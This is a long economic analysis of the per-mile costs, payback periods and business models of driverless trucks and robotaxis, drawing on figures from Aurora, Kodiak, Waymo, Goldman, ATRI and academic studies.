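Goldman's figure of $8.60 a mile for a driverless truck and Bot Auto's figure of $1.89 can both be right. Ordinary running costs of $1.31 and a self-driving kit at 44 cents make up only $1.75 of Goldman's figure. Most of the remaining $6.85 is probably the cost of support staff, technicians and depots that could serve many more trucks than they do now.

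Aurora's accounts also suggest costs well above $1.89 a mile. The company reported spending $6 million to earn $1 million in the first quarter of 2026, and $7 million to earn $2 million in the second. If it earned about $2 a mile, it spent around $12 a mile in the first quarter and $7 in the second. Goldman's figure falls between the two. These estimates are rough because Aurora rounds to the nearest million and doesn't publish its revenue per mile.

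Some of Aurora's trucks also cost more to run than a truck with an ordinary driver, because Aurora pays for both the self-driving equipment and a person in the cab. Transport Topics reports that the truck maker Paccar asked Aurora to put observers back in the cabs of its trucks a few weeks after the first driverless runs in 2025, and that in July 2026 Paccar still had no plans to remove them. Aurora therefore bought trucks from another maker, International, for its new fleet.

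The $6 million and $7 million leave out research, management and sales. With those included, Aurora's operating costs in the second quarter were about $268 million, or around $268 per mile by the same estimate. That figure doesn't help a carrier decide whether to buy a truck, but it matters to investors. Xue and colleagues recommend reporting research spending alongside the cost per mile rather than as part of it.

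Their measure also leaves out interest and personal injury claims, which they would treat as one-time losses. Leaving out interest favors driverless trucks, because their added hardware makes them more expensive to finance. Injury claims can be very large. A $20 million award against a fleet that drives 40 million miles a year would equal 50 cents per mile for that year, although insurance would normally cover much of it.

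Fleet size explains more of the gap than any of these choices. Suppose a company spends $20 million a year on its control center, depots and technicians, and $1.75 a mile on everything else. If each truck covers 150,000 miles a year, the total is about $7.10 a mile with 25 trucks, $2.40 with 200 and $1.90 with 1,000. In practice, depots and support teams grow with the fleet, so the cost per mile wouldn't fall quite that far.

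Bot Auto's $1.89 a mile looks low for a company that has only just started. After the average truck's ordinary costs, it leaves 58 cents a mile, or $133 over 230 miles. A $150,000 kit at average mileage would take $101 of that and remote support about $15, leaving $17 for the inspection, any help on the road and the company's depots. Bot Auto may have a cheaper kit, run its trucks harder than average or have lower fuel and repair bills, but the simplest explanation is that the figure covers little more than what that one trip used up. Houston to Dallas is also a favorable route, a busy highway in a state with mild winters.

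Xue and colleagues warn that a company can make its cost per mile look lower than it is by running only easy routes, reporting only months with good weather, excluding its older trucks, or leaving out the time spent calibrating sensors before departure. It can also count miles that earned no revenue, which lowers the average by increasing the total mileage.

A change of business model can lower a company's cost per mile too. According to 中财网, Aurora also pays for the insurance under Transportation as a Service, and it plans to start moving customers to Driver as a Service in 2027. Its own cost per mile will then drop sharply, because customers will pay for the tractor, fuel and insurance instead.

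Goldman expects the cost of a driverless truck to fall to about $2 a mile by 2035, Axios reports. It also expects driverless trucks to undercut trucks with drivers in 2028, which implies that most of the drop would come early. A steady annual percentage decline from $8.60 to $2 would leave the cost at about $6.20 in 2028. To match the roughly $2.50 cost of a truck with a driver by then, it would have to fall by about 70% in two years, then by only about $0.50 over the next seven.

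Cheaper kits can't produce a fall that large, because even a free kit would take only 44 cents off today's cost. The savings have to come from putting many more trucks on the same support network, so the 2028 date depends on how fast developers can build and fill their fleets. Aurora has delayed its target of 200 driverless trucks from the end of 2026 to the end of February 2027. If fixed costs stay near their present level, Aurora's cost of revenue per mile should fall steeply in the first half of 2027, before the move to Driver as a Service makes the figures harder to compare.

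## How a fleet operator weighs capital against labour

A carrier considering a driverless truck has to weigh a large upfront payment against years of wages it would otherwise pay. Fleet managers have three standard ways to compare the two, and these can rank the same purchases differently.

### Payback, net present value and total cost of ownership

Suppose a carrier adds a $150,000 autonomy kit to a truck that makes 1,000-mile trips. By the previous section's estimates, the truck saves 89 cents a mile after the costs of remote support, inspections, fuelling and rescues, but before the cost of the kit. At ATRI's average mileage, that is about $76,500 a year.

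The payback period is $150,000 / $76,500, or about two years. It is simple to calculate, but it ignores interest and everything that happens after the payback date.

Net present value (NPV) includes both. It converts each future saving into today's money, adds them up and subtracts the price:

NPV = −K + S/(1 + i) + S/(1 + i)² + … + (S + R)/(1 + i)ⁿ

K is the price of the kit, S the yearly saving, i the interest rate, n the number of years and R the amount the kit sells for at the end. At 8%, the first year's saving of $76,500 is worth $70,800 today, and the fifth year's is worth only $52,100. All five savings are worth about $305,400 today, so if the kit has no resale value, the NPV is about $155,400. Any purchase with an NPV above zero earns more than investing the same money at 8%.

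Total cost of ownership is everything a truck costs over the years the carrier keeps it. With a driver, the average truck costs about $200,900 a year, or $1.0 million over five years. With the automation kit, it costs $124,400 a year to run plus $37,600 a year to pay off the kit, or $810,000 over five years. That works out to $1.88 per mile with the kit and $2.34 with a driver.

The kit is a good purchase by all three methods. The methods give different answers when a carrier can afford only one of two purchases. A $3,000 set of aerodynamic panels that saves $2,000 a year in fuel pays back in 18 months, sooner than the kit, but its NPV is only about $5,000. A carrier that ranks purchases by payback would buy the panels first and might never buy the kit.

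Small carriers tend to use the payback period, because an owner with six trucks mainly needs to know when the cash will come back. Large fleets already track their costs per mile, so they compare total cost of ownership. Their finance departments use net present value to choose between trucks and other investments, and many large fleets also set a payback limit.

### How quickly buyers want their money back

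American fleets commonly want new equipment to pay for itself within 18 months to two years. Otto aimed for a similar payback period when it planned its retrofit. A $150,000 kit on a truck with average mileage only just meets that target.

A carrier that requires payback within two years will turn down a kit that lasts five years if it returns less than about 41% a year, even if a truck loan costs 8%. Carriers have some reason to be this cautious, because actual savings are often smaller than vendors promise, and a carrier may need to sell the truck before the later savings arrive.

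Households seldom calculate what a purchase will save them over time. They compare sticker prices, and many treat later savings as if they were worth little. In a 1979 study of air conditioners, the economist Jerry Hausman found that buyers weighed the purchase price against future electricity bills as though interest rates were about 20%. At that rate, ten years of relief from driving, valued at $2,000 a year, is worth about $8,400 on the day of purchase, compared with $13,400 at 8%. The average household in the survey by Daziano and colleagues offered only $4,900 for automation, which implies a rate of about 39%, unless the household values the relief at less than $2,000 a year.

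The evidence is less clear for cars than for air conditioners. Meghan Busse, Christopher Knittel and Florian Zettelmeyer found in 2013 that American car buyers discounted future fuel costs at rates close to those on ordinary car loans. But households may still discount relief from driving more heavily because, unlike fuel savings, it doesn't appear on a bill.

A carrier with a two-year rule is therefore about as impatient as the household that offers $4,900. Fleets have an advantage as buyers because the saving is much larger and they can check it against their payroll.

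### The carriers that would have to buy

ATRI found that in 2025 truckload and refrigerated carriers kept less than one cent of each dollar of revenue after operating costs. Flatbed carriers lost half a cent per dollar, and tank carriers kept four cents. Margins were comfortable only at less-than-truckload carriers and at the largest fleets, those running over 1,000 trucks.

At ATRI's average cost, a 1% margin leaves about $2,000 a year per truck. A $150,000 kit would cost about 74 years of that profit, but it would also raise the yearly profit to about $41,000 if freight rates stayed the same. Carriers with thin margins would gain the most proportionally, but they have the least money to invest.

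ATRI reports that carriers cut their truck counts by 2.4% and their non-driving staff by 7.8% in 2025, and that the average truck got older. Small fleets spent less on trucks and trailers than the year before, while truckload fleets with more than 1,000 trucks spent 16.1% more. These large fleets are the most likely to buy driverless trucks first. Because trucks are ageing, many carriers will have to replace them soon, just as driverless models come on sale.

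Small carriers would struggle to borrow the money for an autonomous truck. More than nine in ten American carriers run ten trucks or fewer. A bank lends to them mainly because it can repossess and sell the truck, and it knows roughly what a five-year-old tractor will fetch. The resale value of a used autonomy kit is still unknown. If the bank counts the kit as worthless, it will lend against only $200,000 of a $350,000 truck, and the carrier will have to find the other $150,000 itself.

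Resale also matters to large truckload carriers, which usually sell their tractors after four or five years, before the big repairs start. If the kit in the example had no resale value, the NPV would be about $47,000 if the truck were sold after three years and about −$14,000 if it were sold after two. The tractor also loses value faster if it runs day and night. By the resale formula used earlier, a $200,000 tractor driven 225,000 miles a year is worth about $38,000 after five years, half what it would be worth at average mileage.

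Self-driving hardware can go out of date quickly. In *AUR Q2 2026 Earnings* (2026), the transcript of a call with analysts, Urmson said that Aurora would phase out its first-generation trucks rather than upgrade them, though it had started running them without drivers only in the spring of 2025. Aurora bears that loss because it operates the trucks itself. A carrier that had bought them could have put drivers back in the cabs, but it would have paid for kits it could no longer use.

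### Three ways to pay for a driverless truck

Aurora and Kodiak both plan to charge carriers by the mile, which removes much of this problem. Under this model, called Driver as a Service, the carrier may not have to buy the truck. According to Market Inference's (2026) summary of Aurora's annual report, third parties may also buy and maintain the fleet, so a leasing company could own the truck for a carrier that can't get a loan.

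Under Transportation as a Service, Aurora holds the operating licence, controls the trucks and insures them, and it aims to charge more than $2 a mile, according to 中财网. The table compares both models with buying the kit outright. The last row uses ATRI's average tractor payments and the $37,600 yearly cost of a $150,000 kit.

| | Buying the kit | Driver as a Service | Transportation as a Service |
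|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $125,000 to $150,000, plus any software fee | $0.85 a mile or more | Over $2 a mile |
| Who pays for the tractor | Carrier | Carrier or leasing company | Aurora |
| Who pays for the kit | Carrier | Probably Aurora | Aurora |
| Who pays for fuel and repairs | Carrier | Carrier | Aurora, with a fuel surcharge |
| Who insures the truck | Carrier | Carrier, with Aurora covering its driving system | Aurora |
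| What ten idle weeks cost the carrier | $11,900 | $4,700 | Nothing, unless it promised a volume |

A carrier that uses Transportation as a Service acts much like a broker, winning a load from a customer and paying Aurora to haul it. Running its own truck costs the average carrier $1.854 a mile before fuel, and Aurora charges $1.50 to $2.00 before the surcharge. The carrier could save up to 35 cents a mile or pay up to 15 cents more. It can also try the technology cheaply because it doesn't have to buy a truck.

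Aurora prefers Driver as a Service because others then pay for the trucks. A thousand tractors at $200,000 each would cost Aurora $200 million. Its finance chief, David Maday, told analysts on the July call that the company was willing to support up to 500 trucks of its own if needed, though he didn't expect to need that many. He expects every customer that signs up for haulage to start adding Driver as a Service trucks the following year. Analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen also consider Driver as a Service the more lucrative model for Aurora, Trucking Dive reports.

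### Whether the 85 cents includes the kit

Aurora's public statements do not list what the fee covers, but most of them suggest that it includes the kit. In the July call, Maday dismissed small increases in component prices because Aurora spreads them over a million miles when calculating gross profit per mile. The cost of the kit would not affect Aurora's profit that way if carriers bought it separately. Aurora also expects its capital spending to fall sharply in 2027, partly because of its "Hardware as a Service" arrangement, under which AUMOVIO charges for the kit by the mile.

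MarketBeat's *Aurora Innovation Touts 250K Incident-Free Driverless Miles, Targets 200+ Trucks in 2026* (2026) reports that Maday described customers as buying trucks "equipped with the Aurora Driver", so the price of the truck may cover some of the equipment. Most likely, the fee covers the sensors and computers, and the truck's price covers the backup brakes, steering and power that the manufacturer builds in.

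The arithmetic also suggests that the fee of 85 cents a mile includes the kit, because hardly any carrier would have a financial reason to sign if it didn't. A $150,000 kit costs 44 cents a mile at average mileage. If the carrier paid for it on top of the fee, the driving would cost $1.29 a mile, well above the $1.028 that a human driver costs. Even a $75,000 kit would bring the total to $1.07. At 225,000 miles a year, a $150,000 kit would still add 18 cents a mile and cancel the whole saving.

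### The carrier's sum at 85 cents a mile

With the kit included, the carrier's yearly saving on driving is the gap between the two prices times the miles:

yearly saving = ($1.028 − $0.85) × miles per year

A truck that runs 225,000 miles a year saves about $40,000. In the table, the carrier also pays an assumed $30,000 extra for a truck with backup systems, and the last column shows how long the saving takes to cover that cost.

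| How the carrier uses the truck | Miles per year | Saving per year | Payback on $30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day and night | 225,000 | $40,100 | 9 months |
| Day and night, with ten idle weeks | 181,700 | $32,300 | 11 months |
| Cautious planning figure | 150,000 | $26,700 | 13 months |
| Today's average | 86,000 | $15,300 | 24 months |
| Today's average, with ten idle weeks | 69,500 | $12,400 | 29 months |

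The first row assumes that the carrier has 225,000 miles of freight, which would otherwise need 2.6 average trucks and their drivers. Idle weeks do limited harm because the fee stops when the truck stops, as a driver's mileage pay would. At average mileage, though, ten idle weeks would push the truck past the two-year limit.

At average mileage, the saving is only 17.8 cents a mile, so it is also sensitive to other costs and to what the carrier spends on drivers. If the carrier pays for inspections and fuelling, which cost 7 cents a mile on the earlier estimate for a 1,000-mile trip, the saving falls to $9,300 a year and the payback takes more than three years. The medium-sized truckload carriers that spend only 93 cents a mile on drivers would save $6,900 a year before paying for inspections and fuelling, but only about a cent a mile afterwards.

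According to MarketBeat, Maday adds about 15 cents a mile to the saving for lower spending on recruitment, turnover, training and workers' compensation, which would raise it to about $74,000 a year at 225,000 miles. The 4 to 8 cents estimated earlier for turnover covers part of the 15 cents, and some carriers may already count the rest in driver benefits. Maday also says Aurora's trucks use about 15% less fuel, which would be worth another 7 cents a mile.

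Higher mileage also brings a saving that the table leaves out. If one tractor does the work of 2.6, the carrier buys fewer tractors, which would save it roughly $10,000 to $20,000 a year on the earlier estimates of wear and ageing. When an analyst asked in July whether customers wanted extra capacity, better use of their trucks or lower driver costs, Urmson said they wanted the first two much more. He has a reason to play down wages, since his customers still need drivers and don't want to alarm them. But the calculations support him, because at 85 cents a mile an average truck saves little, and a carrier can save a lot only by running the truck much harder.

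### What carriers have committed to

Hirschbach's plan to own 500 driverless trucks still rests on a non-binding memorandum. Aurora (2026) announced it in April, saying that binding agreements would follow later in the year and that deliveries would start in 2027. In July, Urmson still called the deal a memorandum and said it would set the pattern for other customers' contracts. On October 28, Kodiak described its own deal as the first publicly announced definitive agreement of its kind, which implies that Hirschbach hadn't announced a final contract by then.

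The plan covers 500 million driverless miles and is worth "hundreds of millions of dollars" to Aurora. That fits the target price of 85 cents a mile, which would bring in $425 million. The plan works out to a million miles per truck, exactly the design life of Aurora's second kit. A truck would take about four and a half years to drive that far at 225,000 miles a year, but nearly 12 years at ATRI's average, so the plan only makes sense if the trucks run day and night.

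Hirschbach has more than 3,000 trucks. If it replaces them every five years, it buys about 600 a year, so taking 500 driverless trucks over two years would make them about two in five of its purchases. At 225,000 miles a year each, they would cover about 44% as many miles as its current fleet does at ATRI's average. Hirschbach says its drivers would move to shorter hauls that get them home daily. It would need a lot more of that work, or would have to let its driver workforce shrink through turnover.

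Kodiak's deal is smaller but binding. DTL Transport, a carrier in Fresno, California, will own and operate 75 trucks and pay Kodiak by the mile, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak Lines Up Fleets for Driverless Trucking* (2026). Wolfe (2026), in *Kodiak and DTL Transport partner to deploy 75 autonomous trucks*, reports that the trucks will haul produce from Dallas to El Paso and Atlanta. Those trips are roughly 640 and 780 miles, close to the most one driver can cover in a shift. The announcement gave no delivery schedule.

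DTL specializes in cross-country runs with two drivers, who can take turns at the wheel, so automation would speed up its deliveries only a little. But a team usually costs more per mile than a single driver, so DTL could save money at a higher Kodiak fee than a carrier with single drivers could. Hirschbach and DTL both haul refrigerated food, which can spoil if it arrives late. Refrigerated carriers have margins below 1%, and paying by the mile lets them automate without buying the self-driving kits.

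Earlier announcements are a reason for caution. S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Kodiak Robotics to equip 800 autonomous fleets with self-driving tech for Loadsmith* describes the logistics company Loadsmith's plan to equip 800 trucks with Kodiak's system from 2025. Kodiak was still working toward its first driverless highway service in late 2026. It has got further with Atlas Energy Solutions, which moves sand for oil wells. Atlas initially committed to 100 driverless trucks and had ten in operation when Heavy Duty Trucking reported on it.

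### Whether to wait for a cheaper kit

A carrier that can afford a driverless truck may still do better to wait. Aurora's cheaper third-generation kit is due in the second half of 2027, and a carrier that buys shortly before then will pay more for older hardware.

Whether to wait depends on what a year of savings is worth. A carrier that waits a year avoids a year's interest and pays the lower price, but it gives up a year's saving. Waiting therefore pays when

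K₀ × (1 + i) − K₁ > S

Suppose the kit costs $150,000 today and will cost $75,000 in a year. If the owner waits, the $150,000 grows to $162,000 at 8% interest and the kit then costs $75,000, so waiting is worth $87,000. Buying now makes sense only if the truck would save more than that during the year. The average truck in the earlier example saves $76,500 a year, so its owner should wait, but the owner of a truck that runs 150,000 miles a year saves $133,500 and should buy now.

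Hardware prices rarely halve in a year, though. If the price declines steadily to Goldman's forecast for 2035, it falls by about 13% a year, or $20,000 in the first year. Including interest, waiting a year would then be worth $32,000, less than half of what the average truck saves in a year. Falling prices are therefore a good reason to wait a few months for a new generation of hardware, but not to wait for years.

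Paying by the mile gives a carrier less reason to wait, because the developer and its supplier bear the loss when a kit becomes outdated. The carrier still bears the risk that its tractor will become outdated. Aurora will stop using its Peterbilt trucks until the third kit is ready, so a tractor built around one generation of hardware may not work with the next. A carrier that commits to 85 cents a mile for years could also end up paying more than others if the fee falls. It could avoid both risks by signing a short contract or by starting with Transportation as a Service.

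### How vendor, carrier and shipper split the saving

The carrier keeps the gap between 85 cents and $1.028 only as long as its customers keep paying the same freight rates. Trucking is very competitive, and carriers whose costs fall can offer lower rates to win loads. Economists have seen this pattern in farming, where Willard Cochrane called it a treadmill in the 1950s. The first farmers to use a new machine earned more, but crop prices fell as others bought it, and eventually farmers needed the machine to stay in business.

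The example below splits the saving on a truck that runs 150,000 miles a year. Replacing the driver saves $1.03 a mile. The developer is assumed to pay for the kit, remote support, inspections, fuelling and rescues, which cost about 45 cents a mile and leave 58 cents to share. In the last row, competition between developers has pushed their fee down to 55 cents a mile.

| Stage | Developer | Carrier | Shipper |
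|---|---|---|---|
| A few carriers have driverless trucks | $0.40 | $0.18 | $0.00 |
| Most carriers on the route have them | $0.40 | $0.02 | $0.16 |
| Several developers compete on price | $0.10 | $0.02 | $0.46 |

As long as a route needs some trucks with drivers, the freight rate has to cover their costs, and carriers with driverless trucks keep the difference between that rate and their own lower costs. Even if Roush fitted out 1,000 trucks in its first year and each ran 225,000 miles a year, they would cover less than 0.4% of the 60 billion miles that Aurora expects to be able to serve by 2028. Nationally, the cost of trucks with drivers will therefore set freight rates for years. That could change much sooner on a few busy routes, where a few hundred driverless trucks might carry a large part of the freight between two cities.

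Large shippers that know driverless trucks are hauling their goods may ask for a discount in the next contract, before the market changes. Developers can also sell haulage directly to shippers, as Bot Auto does, so there is no carrier to share the saving with.

The developer's seemingly large share has to cover research. At 40 cents a mile, a truck that runs 150,000 miles brings Aurora $60,000 a year. The company spent $211 million on research and development in the second quarter of 2026, according to Transport Topics, so it would need about 14,000 such trucks to pay for research at that rate. Competition could cut the fee long before Aurora has that many. Aurora already competes with Kodiak between Dallas and Laredo, one of its best routes. Charger Logistics signed up with Aurora for that route, and Kodiak has begun hauling freight for Charger USA between the same two cities. Developers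 have already spent their research money, so in a price war they could keep selling at any fee above their running costs.

Carriers that don't automate can't count on keeping today's thin profits. Urmson told analysts that within five years, companies without Aurora's technology won't be competitive in long-haul trucking. He has a product to sell, and five years is probably too soon for most routes. But his prediction can come true only if carriers with driverless trucks cut their rates, which would pass most of the saving to shippers. If rates on a route fall by 16 cents a mile, as in the second row of the table, an average truck with a driver goes from making $2,000 a year to losing about $11,700.

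Households don't face this pressure. A family's car is just as useful to it after the neighbors buy driverless ones, so the family can put off switching for as long as it likes.

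## Robotaxis: passenger cars that also earn money while moving

Robotaxis share the truck's main advantages over a family car, so their numbers come much closer to a truck's than a family car's do.

### What a robotaxi saves per mile

A ride-hailing driver earns less per hour than a truck driver but also covers far fewer miles. If truck drivers earn three times as much, as Urmson says, and cost about $41 an hour, a ride-hailing driver costs about $14. That may be too low for cities with minimum pay rules, so the table also shows two higher figures. The table's speeds are averages over a whole shift, including waits between passengers, and its hourly costs exclude the cost of the car.

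| Average speed | Driver at $14 an hour | Driver at $20 an hour | Driver at $25 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 miles an hour | $1.17 | $1.67 | $2.08 |
| 20 miles an hour | $0.70 | $1.00 | $1.25 |
| 30 miles an hour | $0.47 | $0.67 | $0.83 |

Automating the average truck saves $1.03 a mile. If a taxi driver costs $20 an hour, a robotaxi saves more per mile whenever it averages less than about 19 miles an hour, as cars in dense cities often do. The taxi's advantage is clearer in Britain, where *Fully automated vehicles* (Wadud, 2017) put yearly wages at £22,500 over 33,000 miles for a taxi, or 68 pence a mile, and £33,000 over 73,000 miles for a 38-tonne truck, or 45 pence a mile.

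### What a robotaxi saves per year

Waymo doesn't publish mileage per car, but its California filings allow an estimate. Hubbard reports that its cars drove 33.3 million miles in the state in the third quarter of 2026. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat* (Herger, 2026) cites Bloomberg's estimates of more than 1,200 Waymo cars in San Francisco and more than 900 in Los Angeles. If those cars did nearly all the driving, they averaged about 16,000 miles each in the quarter, a rate of about 63,000 a year.

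National figures give a lower number, about 50,000 miles a year per car. Waymo adds about 50 million driverless miles a quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026), and has about 4,000 cars, according to DiMauro's *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (2026). However, some of those cars joined the fleet too recently to have driven for a full quarter. The calculations below use 60,000 miles.

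At an average of 20 miles an hour, a robotaxi has to drive 3,000 hours a year to cover 60,000 miles, or a little over eight hours a day. The average truck moves for only about 1,430 hours a year. At $20 an hour for a driver, the robotaxi saves $60,000 a year, about two-thirds of the truck's $88,400, even if it saves more per mile. It would have to drive 12 hours a day to save as much as the average truck, and 21 hours a day to save as much as one that runs 150,000 miles a year.

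Hubbard reports that Waymo's cars had no rider, and so earned no fare, on 47.9% of their California miles in the third quarter, up from 41.1% in the second. The average ride was 4.25 miles, so the cars drove about 8.2 miles per ride. Ride-hailing drivers also drive empty, and automation saves their pay on those miles. But Waymo's miles with no ride assigned rose 50% in one quarter while rides fell 3%, and a company paying drivers by the hour would probably have sent some of them home. Hubbard suggests several possible causes, including a fleet that grew faster than demand and preparation to serve new areas. If a human fleet would have driven 40% of its miles empty (an assumption), it would have needed only about 52,000 miles per car to carry the same passengers, and the yearly saving from automation falls to about $52,000.

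### The robotaxi's kit and payback

Morgan Stanley estimates that Waymo's new van, the Ojai, costs $125,000, and Sherwood News attributes roughly $85,000 of that to the driverless equipment. It says the older Jaguar needed $120,000 to $130,000 of equipment on top of a $75,000 car. Import duty is only a small part of the Ojai's cost. The United States charges 100% on Chinese electric cars, but Waymo imports stripped-down bodies with a declared value of about $10,000 to $20,000, The Next Web reports.

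A robotaxi also has new running costs. Waymo's remote staff helped its California cars 161,824 times in the quarter. That is 4.9 times per 1,000 miles, or about 290 times a year for each car. If each case takes five minutes of staff time at $40 an hour, the help costs about $1,000 a year per car. Cleaning, charging and inspecting the car at a depot might take an hour a day at $25, or about $9,000 a year. Ride-hailing drivers do most of this work themselves, without separate pay.

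The table compares these figures with the earlier ones for trucks and private cars, ignoring interest. The truck's new running costs are those of the 1,000-mile trip minus the fuel saving. The private car has Waymo's $20,000 of hardware, priced at $30,000 retail.

| | Average truck | Truck, 150,000 miles | Robotaxi | Private car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miles per year | 85,991 | 150,000 | 60,000 | 12,000 |
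| Value per mile | $1.03 | $1.03 | $1.00 | $0.17 |
| Value per year | $88,400 | $154,200 | $60,000 | $2,000 |
| New running costs per year | $12,000 | $21,000 | $10,000 | Not counted |
| Extra cost of the vehicle | $150,000 | $150,000 | $85,000 | $30,000 |
| Payback | 2.0 years | 1.1 years | 1.7 years | 15 years |

The robotaxi pays back sooner than the average truck but later than a truck that runs day and night. Small changes in the assumptions can reverse this order. If a driver cost $14 an hour, the robotaxi would take 2.7 years to pay back, longer than either truck. If its equipment cost only the $20,000 that Waymo quotes for hardware, it would take five months. No plausible change brings the private car's payback time close to those of the other three vehicles.

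Trucks and robotaxis appear to differ more in revenue. The Next Web puts Waymo's revenue at an estimated $350 million a year and its paid rides at more than 500,000 a week, which is about $13.50 a ride. Based on California's figures, Waymo earns about $3.20 per mile with a passenger aboard and $1.65 per mile driven, or $99,000 a year per car. Aurora expects $400,000 a year in revenue from each truck it runs itself. A truck with its self-driving kit costs about $350,000, or 2.8 times as much as an Ojai, so it would earn more per dollar spent on the vehicle. But Aurora's figure is a target for a fleet that doesn't exist yet, while Waymo is already selling rides.

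Waymo's new Ojai van takes up less of its revenue than the Jaguar does. Financed at 8% over five years and driven 60,000 miles a year, a $200,000 Jaguar costs 84 cents a mile, about half of what Waymo earns on that mile. An Ojai costs 52 cents, which leaves $1.13 for electricity, insurance, depots and staff. But Waymo had only about 300 Ojais in service in August, according to ChinaTechNews' *Waymo Rolls Out Next-Gen Robotaxi in Major U.S. Cities* (2026).

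### Studies that compare vehicle types

Researchers compared trucks, taxis and private cars years before anyone could check the results against a working fleet. In the most direct comparison, Wadud added up annual costs for three sizes of British truck, a taxi, and an average car in each household income quintile and in the richest 1%. For private cars, Wadud counted the owner's driving time as a cost, valued it more highly for richer households, and assumed automation would relieve 40% of it.

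For trucks and taxis, he assumed that automation would save only 60% of the driver's pay. Somebody still has to load and unload a truck, and a taxi company needs back-office staff and safety equipment. He priced the kit at £11,400 for a car or taxi and £15,000 for the largest truck, and assumed that automation would cut fuel use by 5%. The table shows his results, except for the last column, which is a separate calculation that divides the price of the kit by the yearly savings in his figures.

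| Vehicle | Change in yearly cost | Percentage change | Payback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38-tonne truck | −£18,976 | −15.0% | 8 months |
| Taxi | −£11,076 | −30.2% | 10 months |
| Private car, richest 1% | −£3,484 | −14.2% | 2.1 years |
| Private car, richest fifth | −£1,195 | −6.4% | 3.7 years |
| Private car, middle fifth | +£689 | +7.9% | 9.4 years |
| Private car, poorest fifth | +£1,370 | +29.6% | 21 years |

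Automating a truck saves more money than automating a taxi, but the taxi saves a larger share of its costs because the driver accounts for more of them. Their payback periods are almost the same. Both saved money in all three of Wadud's scenarios. In the pessimistic one, the average private car became more expensive in every income fifth, and only the richest 1% of private owners still gained. Cheaper automation kits changed the result for private cars far more than longer ownership did. With a £4,000 kit, the average household broke even in every income fifth except the poorest.

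Several of his inputs are out of date. He expected the truck's kit to cost only about a third more than the car's, and both proved far more expensive. At today's estimates of $150,000 for the truck and $85,000 for the car, converted at $1.30 to the pound, and with his wage figures unchanged, either vehicle would take about five years to pay back. He also assumed that the taxi would drive only 33,000 miles a year. At Waymo's 60,000, its payback period falls to about two and a half years. British wages have also risen, so these periods are too long, but how the taxi compares with the truck depends heavily on how far the taxi drives.

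Wadud also thought that cars able to drive themselves on any highway ("something everywhere") would probably arrive before vehicles that do all the driving but only in certain cities ("everything somewhere"), because city driving is complex. Robotaxis have instead followed the city version. Wadud had said this was possible, and he named taxi companies as the likeliest early buyers of driverless cars.

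In *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of self-driving vehicles on the road*, which preceded their 2019 journal article on trucks and cars, the Swedish economists Peter Andersson and Pernilla Ivehammar calculated the costs and benefits to Sweden of raising the share of self-driving vehicles on its roads. The largest benefits came from needing fewer truck drivers and from lowering the cost of car drivers' time. Passenger traffic accounted for most of the benefits and most of the costs because most traffic is cars, but freight had the larger net benefit. This fits the earlier calculations for a single vehicle, in which each car gains little and its equipment uses up much of the gain.

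Bösch, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Cost-based analysis of autonomous mobility services*, found that automation would cut the cost of an ordinary city taxi in Switzerland by about 85%, from 2.73 to 0.41 Swiss francs per passenger-kilometer. The cost of a private car would rise slightly, from 0.48 to 0.50 francs, because the owner buys the equipment but has no driver's wage to save. They concluded that robotaxis and shared vans would serve areas where too few people travel together to fill a bus, while buses and trains would stay cheaper in dense cities.

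The taxi figure was based on automation adding about 20% to the price of a car, but the Ojai costs more than three times as much as the van it is based on. Waymo's riders pay around $2 per kilometer, several times the cost the study estimated, partly because that price also covers depots, support staff and empty miles. The finding about private cars has held up better, since it depends only on the owner having no driver to pay.

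Robotaxis have a harder time competing on cost with a car someone already owns than with a new one. *Autonomous taxis & public health* (Nunes and Hernandez, 2020) argues that driverless cars can reduce pollution and road deaths only if they become cheap enough for many people to use. According to GardnerWeb's *Study*, a related editorial estimated that a robotaxi ride costs at least three times as much as running an older car. Waymo's price of $3.20 a mile is consistent with that estimate. A household that bought 12,000 miles of rides a year would spend about $38,000 at that price, or $12,000 at the $1 a mile that Goldman considers possible. At the lower price, some families would start to consider giving up a car.

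### Waymo's fleet and its losses

Robotaxis reached commercial scale in the United States largely through Waymo, whose rides tripled to 15 million in 2025, according to 商傳媒's *Waymo自動駕駛營收成長虧損擴大 Alphabet仍重金投資AI* (2026). Waymo now has 4,000 cars and plans a much larger fleet. Stumpf's *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (2026) reports an interim target of 8,000 by the end of 2026.

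To pay for the expansion, Waymo borrowed $5 billion in October from lenders led by PIMCO, Blackstone and Sixth Street. At Morgan Stanley's figure of $125,000 per car, 16,000 more cars would cost $2 billion, so the loan could cover all of them. Waymo's lenders are probably relying more on the company and its parent, Alphabet, than on the resale value of its Ojai cars. Small carriers, by contrast, may find that banks refuse to lend against an autonomy kit at all.

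Waymo also develops the technology, buys the cars and sells the rides, so it doesn't have to persuade anyone else to buy, whereas Aurora and Kodiak have to convince carriers with thin margins. Waymo can therefore put cars on the road before they are profitable, as long as Alphabet and other investors are willing to wait. The payback figures leave out this advantage.

Alphabet reports Waymo's results as part of a division called Other Bets. In the third quarter of 2026, the division had revenue of $372 million and an operating loss of $2.05 billion, according to Hong (2026), in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*. A year earlier the loss was $1.43 billion. Nobody outside Alphabet knows how much of the loss is Waymo's. If Waymo accounted for all of the division's spending, it would have spent about $48 for each driverless mile. By a similar rough estimate, Aurora's operating costs in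 the second quarter were around $268 a mile. Waymo has spread its fixed costs over many more miles, but it is still a long way from recovering its research spending.

### Pony.ai, Baidu and Tesla

The best evidence that a robotaxi can cover its own costs comes from China. Pony.ai had 2,768 robotaxis at the end of September 2026, according to *小马智行* (2026), an analysis on the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网. Its average car began to earn more than its costs in Guangzhou in November 2025 and in Shenzhen in February 2026. These costs include depreciation on the car and its kit, charging, maintenance, remote support, insurance and ground staff.

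Chinese taxi drivers earn much less than American ones, so a robotaxi there competes with cheaper labour. Pony.ai's cars still make money, probably because their equipment is cheaper. Pony.ai's chief technology officer, Lou Tiancheng, says 100 cars need only three people for daily operations. The company hasn't said whether those three include remote support staff and engineers. If they do, the support cost per car is far below the figure assumed above for Waymo.

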